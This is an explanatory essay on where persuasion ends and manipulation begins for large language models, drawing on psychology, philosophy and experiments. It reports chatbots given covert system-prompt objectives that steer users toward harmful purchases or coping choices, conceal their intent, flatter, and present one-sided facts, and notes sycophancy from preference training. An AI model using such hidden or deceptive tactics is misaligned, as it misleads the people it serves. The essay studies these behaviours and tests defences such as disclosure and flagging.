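# Persuasion and manipulation by large language models: where the line falls, and whether psychological insight raises the risk

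## What psychologists mean by persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Manipulation usually means influence that people think worse of, such as a guilt trip or deliberately leaving out a fact. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now advise people, sell them things and keep them company, so the difference matters in practice to lawmakers and the companies that build the models.

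One short version of the worry comes from Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, a survey of research on whether language models could be conscious. They list four risks that conscious models might bring, and one of the four is "persuasion and manipulation". Persuasion, they write, uses logic, facts or emotional resonance to change what users think or do, while manipulation "involves unfair or hidden control and exploitation for self-gain". They then claim that a model with deeper psychological insight can tailor its strategies, and that this raises the risks of sycophancy, emotional manipulation and persuasion. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or please the user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's own interests.)

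Chen and colleagues do not define "psychological insight". The closest concept in their survey is theory of mind, the capacity to understand that other people have their own beliefs, desires and emotions, and to predict their behaviour from these. A fair reading of the term is therefore the ability to infer what a person believes, feels, wants or is like, and to predict how they will react. A program that guesses well about people would have this ability without needing to be conscious, so the claim is worth examining whether or not any model is conscious.

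The list of risks includes persuasion, which is a little odd because the definition just before the list mentions logic and facts. Presumably persuasion is included because a very persuasive machine is dangerous even when it uses logic and facts, since it might argue for bad things. If so, the line between persuasion and manipulation matters less than the definitions suggest.

The definitions have three citations: a 1987 paper by the psychologist David Buss and colleagues, a book by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, and a textbook by James Stiff and Paul Mongeau. The claim about insight has no citation, and experiments will have to settle it. The definitions can be checked against the psychology literature, starting with the Buss paper, the only one of the three sources with "manipulation" in its title.

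### Manipulation as a neutral word

Buss, Gomes and colleagues (1987), in *Tactics of Manipulation*, studied how people come to live in surroundings that match their personalities. They proposed that people select some surroundings, for instance by choosing a partner, evoke others by unintentionally provoking reactions, and manipulate the surroundings they already have by deliberately altering them. The paper defines manipulation by "the tactics used intentionally to coerce, influence, change, invoke, and exploit the environment" and adds, "No insidious or malevolent intent need be implied by the mechanism of manipulation."

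An earlier passage, which follows the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, defines the manipulation of living things as the ways organisms influence and exploit the senses and "behavioral machinery" of other organisms. Neither definition contains "unfair" or "hidden". Both contain "exploit", which may be the source of the survey's "exploitation", but Buss and colleagues apply the same vocabulary to the raw materials people use to build shelters. They also don't mention self-gain, saying only that manipulation implies influence for some reason, purpose or goal.

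The study shows how broad the word is. Buss and colleagues asked 67 students what they do when they want a romantic partner to do something, or to stop doing something, and built a list of 35 acts from the answers. Then 118 students, in 59 couples who had dated for at least six months, rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to do each act, and how likely their partner was. A factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together, gave six tactics. The ratings below are the students' ratings of themselves, for getting a partner to do something.

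| Tactic | Typical act | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Explaining why one wants it done | 5.31 |
| Charm | Paying compliments | 3.13 |
| Regression | Pouting or sulking | 2.17 |
| Coercion | Demanding, yelling, threatening | 1.81 |
| Silent treatment | Ignoring the partner until they agree | 1.79 |
| Debasement | Lowering oneself | 1.44 |

Giving reasons was by far the most common form of "manipulation" in the study. The students' partners rated reason at 5.38, which suggests the students were not just flattering themselves. Buss's follow-up, *Manipulation in close relationships* (1992), extended the list to twelve tactics. It kept reason and included "hardball", which combines threats, lies and violence. Because "manipulation" here covers both reasoning and violence, the term cannot distinguish unfair influence from fair influence.

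According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Buss and colleagues use the word manipulation "more or less as a synonym for 'influence'". The entry accepts that this neutral sense may suit scientific work on how organisms affect one another, though the neutral sense leaves out the disapproval people normally mean to express when they call something manipulation.

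The 1987 paper contains traces of the ordinary sense of manipulation. Buss and colleagues mention earlier research on Machiavellianism, a personality style marked by cynicism and shrewdness. They also suggest that partners disagreed most about debasement because it is "more covert" than the other tactics, and agreed most about coercion because it is the most open. But the tactics vary in how covert they are, so covertness can't be what makes them all manipulation in this paper. People who scored high on a scale of being calculating also tended to use all of the tactics more, including reason, which makes it hard to divide people neatly into honest reasoners and schemers.

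The survey's definition doesn't come from Buss, and its wording is much closer to a dictionary's. *Persuasion and Manipulation* (2008), a UXmatters article for designers, quotes the Merriam-Webster entry for "manipulate", which refers to unfair means and one's own advantage. The survey's definition is therefore a respectable account of how English speakers use the word.

### Two routes to a changed mind

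Petty and Cacioppo's theory is a more promising source for a line, because it divides persuasion in two. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) offers an explanation for conflicting results in the research. An expert speaker, for example, made a message more convincing in some experiments, had no effect in others, and made it less convincing in a few. Petty and Cacioppo argue that such effects depend on how much the listener thinks. They use "elaboration" to mean the extent to which someone carefully considers the information relevant to the issue. Its likelihood depends on whether the person has the motivation and the ability to do so.

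When both are high, people tend to take the central route. They examine the arguments, compare them with what they already know, and form a view on the merits. When either is low, they tend to take the peripheral route and rely on a cue, such as the speaker's likeability or expertise, or the apparent number of arguments. Thinking comes in degrees, so the two routes are the ends of a scale. Petty and Cacioppo expect changes of mind by the central route to last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) judged that this model and a close relative, Chaiken and Eagly's heuristic-systematic model, had inspired the "lion's share" of persuasion research.

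An experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, shows the two routes. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recorded message in favour of a compulsory final exam for seniors, and varied three things. Students heard either that the exam might start the following year or that it would be ten years away. The message gave either eight strong arguments with statistics or eight weak ones that relied on quotation and anecdote. Its stated source was a report by either a high-school class or a national commission led by a Princeton professor.

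On average, both the quality of the arguments and their source affected how much students agreed. But students who might have to take the exam responded mostly to the quality of the arguments. Attributing the arguments to the expert source rather than the high-school class produced significantly more agreement only among students for whom the exam was ten years off.

Nothing in the elaboration likelihood model implies that persuasion and manipulation, as the survey distinguishes them, correspond to the central and peripheral routes.

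Relying on a cue is often sensible. Petty and Cacioppo quote earlier researchers who said that it may be irrational to scrutinise every message one disagrees with, since nobody has the time. They add that someone who lacks the knowledge to judge an argument may have to rely on the credibility of the source. A patient who takes a drug because a competent doctor recommends it has followed the peripheral route, but no one has manipulated her. Using a cue can also take a fair amount of thought. A listener may notice that a speaker is arguing against his own interests, conclude that he is probably honest, and accept what he says. Petty and Cacioppo still class this as peripheral, because the listener has not weighed the arguments.

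Persuasion through the central route can also be dishonest. Careful thought works on whatever information it gets, so a liar with convincing statistics can lead people to a false conclusion this way, and may prefer to if he wants the belief to last. The Missouri experiment is a mild example. It deceived students about the source of the message, since the same speaker made all the recordings and the story about a new chancellor collecting policy proposals was a cover. The experimenters had good scientific reasons for the deception and explained it afterwards. The two-route model covers whether a student used the source as a cue, but not whether the experimenters described the source truthfully.

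Still, people on the peripheral route are easier to take advantage of because they aren't checking the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo also allow that attitudes may sometimes change without the person being aware of it. A manipulator may or may not exploit this weakness.

### What the textbooks include

Textbook definitions of persuasion might still exclude manipulation. Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* starts from a book by Daniel O'Keefe, who is wary of strict definitions because every concept has borderline cases. He looks instead for what clear cases of persuasion have in common, and finds five features: the attempt to influence someone succeeds, the persuader intends it, the other person has some freedom, the influence works through communication, and it changes the person's mental state, whatever its effect on their behaviour.

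Other textbooks differ on details. In Richard Perloff's definition, which the teaching chapter *A Definition of Persuasion* adopts, communicators "try to convince other people", so a failed attempt still counts, and they do so in "an atmosphere of free choice". Miller and Levine, in *Persuasion*, define it as an intentional act of communication that excludes force and achieves private acceptance, so merely going along with someone would not be enough. Petty and Cacioppo use the word more loosely than any of these, for any change of attitude that results from exposure to a communication, and don't mention intent. B. J. Fogg, who studied persuasive technology, defined persuasion as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour without coercion or deception. His definition doesn't require argument, as UXmatters points out, so technology can take its place.

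For studying chatbots, Perloff's version has an advantage over O'Keefe's, because it keeps the attempt apart from the result. From here on, persuasion means an intentional attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, and how well the attempt works is a separate question. (Whether a language model can intend anything is a hard question too, but the developers and businesses that set its goals certainly can.)

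Fogg's definition rules out deception, but none of the others requires the persuader to be fair or open. A guilt trip, flattery or a lie has all five of O'Keefe's features if it succeeds. Under the textbook definitions, then, manipulation is mostly a kind of persuasion, whereas Buss counts persuading with reasons as a kind of manipulation. Neither usage supports treating the two as opposites, as the survey does.

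A narrower term for what the survey calls "logic" and "facts" is rational persuasion, which means openly offering facts and reasons that the other person can examine and reject. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what lies between the two. Shlomo Cohen, in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), adds deception as a third point of comparison and argues that none of the three is enough to explain manipulation.

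Coercion means getting someone to act by force or threat, so that refusing is no longer a reasonable option. Textbook definitions of persuasion include a condition of freedom to exclude coercion, but the boundary is unclear. Worthington gives the example of a student who threatens to evict her roommate unless the roommate lends her a textbook. The roommate could refuse but would risk eviction, and Worthington leaves open whether this is persuasion.

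Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. It overlaps heavily with manipulation, though perhaps not completely, because someone can nag without saying anything untrue.

Nudges are harder to classify, and philosophers have not agreed on which ones are manipulative. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term for subtle, noncoercive influences deliberately built into a choice to help people choose better. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that patients are more likely to agree than if they hear the equivalent 10% death rate. Another example is a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level, which hardly counts as communication. Defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to present the number one way or the other, and that some dish must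 sit at eye level. The entry responds with the example of a man on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. He isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was bound to happen.

### How chatbots learn to talk, and how researchers measure persuasion

A chatbot's way of talking comes from several stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which includes a lot of argument and advertising. Then people compare different replies to the same request, and developers train the model to give more replies of the kind people prefer. Since people often like to hear that they are right, this step may be one reason models flatter.

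Finally, the developer or a business that uses the model can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. It might set a polite tone or tell the model which products to recommend. It can also contain a covert objective, a goal that nobody mentions to the user.

To find out whether such a system persuades, researchers run randomized trials like those used to test drugs. Suppose they recruit 2,000 people and assign them at random to two groups. One group spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for higher parking charges, and the control group spends ten minutes with the same chatbot on an unrelated subject. Afterwards, 46% of the first group and 40% of the control group support higher charges, so the effect is six percentage points. Because people were assigned at random, only the conversation or chance can explain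 the difference between the groups. Without a control group, the researchers could not separate the chatbot's influence from other influences, such as that week's news.

Studies differ in what they count. In the parking example, the six points are a share of people. In many other studies, participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and the reported effect is the average difference between groups. Six points on that scale might mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. The meaning of the number also depends on the control group. Comparing with people who read nothing on the subject measures the whole effect of the conversation, while comparing with people who read a good leaflet measures only what the chatbot adds beyond the leaflet.

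The timing of the control group can also be a problem. In the Missouri experiment, Petty and colleagues added a control group of 18 students, who heard no message, about two years after the main study, when the journal's reviewers suggested it. They then had to check against older pilot data that student opinion on the exam hadn't changed in the meantime. It apparently hadn't, and their main comparisons were between groups that had all heard a message, so the late control group did little harm.

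### A warranty and six ways to sell it

An effect in percentage points measures how far people moved. A six-point shift looks the same whether it came from good arguments or from scaring people, so it helps to compare cases where the outcome stays fixed and only the method changes.

Imagine a student who is buying a £600 laptop online. She asks the shop's AI assistant whether to add a two-year warranty for £120. The risk that the laptop fails is 5% a year and a repair costs £250, so without the warranty her expected loss is about

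2 × 0.05 × £250 = £25.

The warranty costs nearly five times that. It would pay for itself on average only if the risk of failure were 24% a year. The laptop has about a 90% chance of lasting the two years without a fault, but if it does fail, she has to find £250 at short notice. Someone with no savings might reasonably pay £95 more than the expected loss to be sure of never facing that bill.

Here are six replies the assistant might give. All of them favour buying.

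- (a) The accurate figures, including the £25, with the case for paying extra for certainty.
- (b) A reminder that a breakdown during her exams would hurt, which is true.
- (c) An exaggerated fear of failure: laptops like this one die all the time, and she could lose everything.
- (d) Praise for her prudence. Someone as careful as she is will obviously want to be covered.
- (e) True facts, but only those that favour the warranty. The £250 repair bill is there and the 5% is missing, and nothing tells her that the assistant's operator earns a commission on each sale.
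- (f) Nagging. Each time she declines, the question comes back, with a little more about how she would be letting down the parents who are paying for the laptop.

Buss would call all six tactics of manipulation, classing (a) as reason and (d) as charm. His list of 35 acts also includes something like (f), repeating the request from different angles. O'Keefe would call all six persuasion if the customer bought the warranty, although by the tenth repetition of (f) she might not have the measure of freedom his definition requires.

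The two-route model separates them a little better. Praise is a cue and has no bearing on whether laptops break. The figures in (a) are arguments, and since the £120 matters to her, she will probably weigh them. But (b) is hard to place because her exam date is both a good reason to worry about a breakdown and a source of anxiety. That anxiety could be called fitting, since its kind and strength suit the facts, while the fear in (c) is out of proportion to a 5% risk. Either emotion could make her think harder about the warranty or stop her thinking, and the model has no separate category for a fear that the facts don't justify.

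The survey's own definitions fit some of the replies better. Reply (b) looks like "emotional resonance", so it counts as persuasion, and the commission in (e) is hidden. But (c) also works by emotional resonance, and it counts as manipulation only if exaggeration is "unfair", a word Chen and colleagues don't define. Nothing about (f) is hidden from her. "Self-gain" also fits awkwardly, because the money from the sale goes to the businesses behind the assistant, not to the model.

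Reply (e) is the hardest case for the psychology. Every sentence in it is true, and she may weigh it as carefully as she would weigh (a), but she would surely have liked to know about the commission first.

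## The view that manipulation is hidden influence

One popular account defines manipulation as influence that its target can't see, and the undisclosed commission in reply (e) is a natural example. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version of this account in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered manipulation covert in that the target doesn't know or understand how someone is influencing her. The best-known version comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence". They mean influencing people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and that "they couldn't easily become aware of".

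Under the second condition, a shop hasn't hidden its commissions from a customer who skims past a clear notice about them. She doesn't know about the commissions, but she could easily have found out.

The view is appealing because people can't guard against an influence they haven't noticed. A customer who realises that a salesman is flattering her, for example, can discount the flattery. This would explain why manipulation seems to undermine reason, and also autonomy, if autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them. The view also fits many clear cases, including misdirection, lies and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement).

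The hidden-influence view suits chatbots particularly well. The customer can't see the system prompt, and the conversation is private, so journalists and rival firms don't read it as they might read a newspaper advertisement. She also can't compare her answers with what the assistant tells other people, and doing so might not help much, since models vary their wording between conversations. Advertising in a chat also isn't visibly separated from the rest of the conversation. On a search page a shopper can scroll past the sponsored results, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that in a conversation the same model answers the question, selects the products and describes them.

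### What exactly is hidden?

"Hidden influence" can mean at least three things. The influence itself may be hidden, as when a shop plays slow music and customers stay longer without knowing why. Or the customer may know that someone is trying to persuade her but not notice the technique, such as leaving out a failure rate. Or she may misread the persuader's intention. Radim Belohrad emphasizes intention, writing that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Gregory Whitfield's definition similarly requires methods that "obscure and render deniable" what the manipulator intends.

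These versions have different implications for the warranty case. Suppose the shop's assistant presents itself as an impartial adviser, while its system prompt includes an instruction to sell warranties.

| Reply | Influence hidden? | Technique hidden? | Intention hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Accurate figures | No | No | Yes |
| (b) True reminder about exams | No | No | Yes |
| (c) Exaggerated fear | No | Yes | Yes |
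| (d) Praise | No | If she takes it as sincere | Yes |
| (e) One-sided facts | Perhaps, as it reads like plain information | Yes | Yes |
| (f) Nagging | No | No | No, after a few rounds |

The technique version gives the most sensible answers, although Susser and colleagues' second condition complicates them. If the customer can look up laptop failure rates in a minute, she could easily become aware of the exaggeration in (c), so (c) might not count as manipulation. Reply (e) more clearly counts, because she has no reason to suspect a commission.

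Most people would say the intention version gets (a) and (f) the wrong way round. It also makes the verdict depend on something outside the replies. If the assistant had first told her that the shop wanted it to sell her a warranty, nearly every "yes" in the last column would become a "no", even if its replies stayed the same. Whitfield can avoid part of this because he asks whether the methods obscure the intention, and a full set of figures arguably doesn't obscure anything.

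### Open pressure and unnoticed help

The nagging in (f) is a problem for all three versions. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither what he is doing nor what he wants. Adolescents who press a friend to smoke are equally open, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what the other person wants. Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, uses these examples against the view because people commonly call them manipulation.

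Whitfield replies that the manipulator doesn't need to conceal his intentions completely, as long as he could plausibly deny them. This accounts for some guilt trips, since a mother who sighs that she will be alone again at Christmas can say she was only describing her plans. It works much less well for the teenager, who couldn't deny wanting the phone and has no reason to try. Noggle doubts that people must be able to deny their intentions for nagging and peer pressure to work or to count as manipulation, and he seems right. A defender of the view could instead classify nagging as pressure rather than manipulation, but this gives up part of what people ordinarily mean by "manipulation".

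There are also hidden influences that hardly anyone would call manipulation. Suppose a nurse notices that an elderly patient isn't drinking enough, and moves his glass to the side where he usually reaches. He drinks more and never realises why. One could defend her by saying that she would explain if he asked, or that he would thank her, but those defences depend on her openness or her good purpose. Under the definition, all that matters is whether he noticed the influence or could easily have noticed it.

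So being hidden is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. Hidden influence could still be what makes manipulation by chatbots dangerous. Several teams have run experiments on models with hidden aims.

### Models with a covert objective

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, studied a case in which the model doesn't argue with anyone. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side in its suggestions. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

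In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot a definite goal. Each of their 233 participants considered three imaginary decisions, either all about money (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication, a clothes shop) or all about feelings (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend, criticism at work). Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a cheap product that showed signs of an online scam and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget, and the harmful ways of coping included self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

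All the chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral chatbot had instructions to give unbiased help. A second had the covert objective of steering the participant toward a particular harmful option. A third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation strategies, such as charm and guilt trips.

| Outcome | Neutral agent | Covert objective | Objective plus strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
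| Switched to a harmful option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, feelings | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option, money | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option, feelings | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, money | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, feelings | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

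(The first row follows the paper's results section. The abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the covert one, which still leaves a large gap.)

The list of strategies made no significant difference to people's choices. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people without sophisticated tactics. But the agent without the list still had the participant's personality scores and a points system that rewarded success, and it was instructed to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The experiment therefore compares a model that has to come up with its own tactics with one that has a list of them. A model's training text contains a lot of advertising, so it isn't surprising that the list added little.

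A business wouldn't need to hire a psychologist to build such an agent, and an inspector who searched system prompts for named tactics could miss it. But the experiment can't show that concealment caused the effect. Testing that would require another agent that openly told participants which option it was promoting, and open persuasion might have influenced them nearly as much. The participants' comments are weak evidence that concealment helps. In the money decisions, the agent with the list aroused suspicion about twice as often and didn't lead to more harmful choices, perhaps because participants noticed its tactics. But each group had only about 40 people, so the difference in suspicion is based on a handful of comments.

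In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

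Four of the six groups talked to a model with a hidden incentive, which was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or prosocial, favouring the user's wellbeing. For each incentive, the model used participants' profiles in one group and gave generic answers in the other. The two control groups talked to a model with no hidden incentive, one with the profiles and one without.

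Participants' ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points. This average counts movement in either direction and includes the control groups, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. A better measure is the odds of moving towards the harmful belief, which harmful incentives roughly doubled. If 40 people in 100 would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the number to about 57. As in the study by Sabour and colleagues, it's hard to say how much of this effect comes from the incentive being hidden, because the models' prompts also suggested manipulative tactics.

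The prosocial incentives are similar to the nurse example. A lonely user may get good advice about finding company without knowing that the model was instructed to steer him toward it. If hidden influence is always manipulation, he has been manipulated too. Shen and colleagues partly accept this, since they treat whether something is manipulation and whether it is wrong as separate questions. Besides hiddenness, they consider whether the influence exploits vulnerabilities and whether it targets the individual.

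### Does telling people help?

If manipulation depends on being hidden, exposing it should weaken it. Alan Strudler wrote in 2005 that someone manipulates a person if they change the person's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. Susser and colleagues' definition doesn't require the influence to depend on being hidden, so it also covers hidden influence that might work just as well in the open. But anyone who hopes that disclosure will protect people has to assume that the influence depends at least partly on being hidden.

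The simplest disclosure is a label saying that the text comes from an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed them. Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author, though people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds.

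An AI label may not tell people anything new in a live conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI, including 98–99% of those who saw no label.

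A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which stated the position it would argue for and its method of persuasion, and told it to conceal its goal. This group moved by 6.3 points, half as much. They argued back more, at least in their own minds, and rated the conversation as more manipulative, although the chatbot was identical for everyone.

This is the best evidence here that a hidden intention accounts for some of the chatbot's persuasive effect. But the part of the effect that disappeared after disclosure isn't necessarily a measure of manipulation, because disclosure can make people discount good arguments along with bad ones. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence. If those facts were accurate, it was doing something close to reply (a) without disclosing its position. A customer who becomes wary of (a) when she learns that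 the shop wants a sale hasn't found any mistake in the figures. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also disclosed the intention, the method and the concealment together, so their result doesn't show which mattered most.

Disclosing a commercial interest has worked less well. Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, after randomly marking a fifth of the products as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot instructed to persuade them, 61.2% did. When readers were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label, the figure was still 55.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The study was too small to reliably detect an effect of less than about ten points, so the warning may have helped a little, but most of the chatbot's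 effect remained.

A likely reason is that a "Sponsored" label on a book doesn't reveal how a chatbot persuades people in conversation. The chatbots described the other books flatly and added caveats to them, much as in reply (e), and this predicted people's choices better than any of the ways they praised the sponsored books.

Salvi and colleagues also tested a chatbot told to hide its intent. Only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias, compared with 22.3% without that instruction. But the share choosing a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%. To stay unnoticed, the chatbot tailored its pitch less and described the other books more fairly. A business may therefore have to choose between strong influence and influence that is hard to spot.

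Knowing about a conflict of interest may not help people much if they can't check the advice. In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, participants chose between two providers of funds that tracked the same index. One provider's fees made it the worse choice however the market moved, but it was hard to tell which provider that was. Compared with no advice, a chatbot promoting the worse provider cut the share of correct choices by 29.3 percentage points. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's, with a disclosed financial interest, made no significant difference, and an investor who learns of that interest still doesn't know which fees are lower overall.

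General warnings did no better with writing assistants. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about societal issues with biased autocomplete suggestions, and their attitudes moved towards the positions the suggestions favoured. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people before or after the task that the AI was biased, and that "nothing helped". Such warnings don't identify which suggestions are slanted, or how. Most participants didn't notice the bias or the change in their views.

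### Flagging each tactic as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried to supply that detail with DISARM, a chat interface that flags manipulation during the conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, the user sees a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply shows the type of pressure. Clicking the tag highlights the phrase and shows the name of the tactic, with an explanation of how it may be affecting the user and which hidden incentive it may serve.

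The researchers tested DISARM on 488 Americans who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those with an ordinary chat window moved 15.30 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.30 points for those with DISARM, a 78% reduction. The DISARM group also trusted the chatbot's intentions less and saw its advice as more biased. People's confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the flags don't seem to have left people generally unsure of themselves.

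It is by far the largest effect of any disclosure described here, and it fits the idea that people can resist a technique once they see it. Even so, most people didn't confront the chatbot. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of messages and carried on without resisting in about 40%.

However, every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so we don't know how DISARM would affect people's response to honest advice. Tagging a good adviser's messages as "emotional pressure" might also make people ignore the advice, and part of the 78% could come from the accusation itself. The study also didn't separate the effect of the tags from the effects of the explanations and the opening warning.

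The larger obstacle is that DISARM read the tactics from a plan the chatbot made before writing each reply, so it didn't have to detect them. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model agreed with them barely more than chance would predict. Outside the laboratory, usually only the business doing the persuading has the plan or the system prompt, and its account of its own purposes could be as misleading as the chatbot.

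## The view that manipulation works by trickery or pressure

A teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing, and a nurse who quietly moves a patient's glass does him no wrong, so hiding may not be the problem with manipulation. Some philosophers look instead at what the influence does to the person's judgement. They disagree about whether a manipulator avoids the target's reasoning, feeds it something faulty, or wears it down.

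### Getting around someone's reason

Many philosophers hold that manipulators bypass or subvert their targets' rational capacities. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the dominant view, if any view is dominant, and rejects it. The usual example is subliminal advertising, in which a message flashes past too quickly to notice and the audience then buys a Coke. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work like that, but if it did, almost everyone would call it manipulation.

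The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a dilemma about how literally to take "bypass". Taken strictly, the word covers very little. The warranty customer reads every reply, understands it and makes a decision, so none of the six replies bypasses her reason. Even the exaggerated fear in (c) gives her something to reason about.

If "bypassing reason" is read loosely to mean any influence that isn't rational, the definition covers far too much. A graphic warning about smoking may influence a smoker even if it contains nothing he didn't know. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks others to imagine being on the receiving end, which is often more a matter of feeling than of fact. Someone who wears a good suit to an interview gives the employer almost no evidence about what he is like on other days. It would be strange to call all of these manipulation.

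One response is to treat emotions as part of reason, so that a frightening picture can be rational persuasion. But some appeals to emotion are clearly manipulative, and the definition was meant to distinguish those from the rest.

The loose version still influences AI research. In *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, Kong (2025) plans a dataset to train programs to tell manipulation from rational persuasion, assuming that manipulation relies on fast, automatic thinking and rational persuasion on slow, deliberate thinking. This assumption has the same problem as equating manipulation with the peripheral route, since a patient who trusts a competent doctor also takes a shortcut but is not being manipulated.

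The division may also be hard to find in what models write. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar et al., 2025) compared texts by twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty. The researchers prompted the models for emotional arguments, rational arguments, or arguments of no specified kind. They then used a program to count words in psychological categories such as insight, certainty, sadness and anger.

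The emotional prompts produced more words for anxiety and sadness, but words for anger were more common under the rational prompts. The emotional prompts also produced more words in nearly every category that the researchers had chosen as a sign of *rational* persuasion. The main exception was words about causes, which most models used more when the prompt didn't ask for emotion.

These results are only word counts, and they don't measure any reader's opinion. "Imagine knowing you could have saved her" contains a word for thinking but offers no argument. Some of the anger may also come from the topics. The results are therefore weak evidence for the conclusion by Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues that emotional prompts lead to more complex reasoning. A safer conclusion is that vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a text appeals to reason.

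Four researchers also read 517 of the texts, looking for six classic principles of influence. Under the rational prompts, the models relied mostly on authority and on "social proof" (what other people do or believe). Petty and Cacioppo would class both as cues. Under the emotional prompts, the models appealed more to liking and to people's wish to be consistent, and used social proof even more.

### Faulty beliefs, feelings and attention

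A manipulator can work through someone's reasoning instead of avoiding it. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, while knowing that they are bad. Reply (c) fits this well, because "Laptops like this one die all the time" would be an excellent reason to buy a warranty if it were true.

Some manipulators offer no reasons, though. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill gives the example of a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell makes visitors more likely to bid.

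Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, covers such cases with a broader account, which philosophers now often call the trickery account. He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should pay attention to the ones that matter for the decision at hand. Desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

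The smell of cookies is a very poor reason to buy a house, but the account explains why the same smell is harmless in a bakery, where it is a good reason to want a cookie. Barnhill also uses the bakery example.

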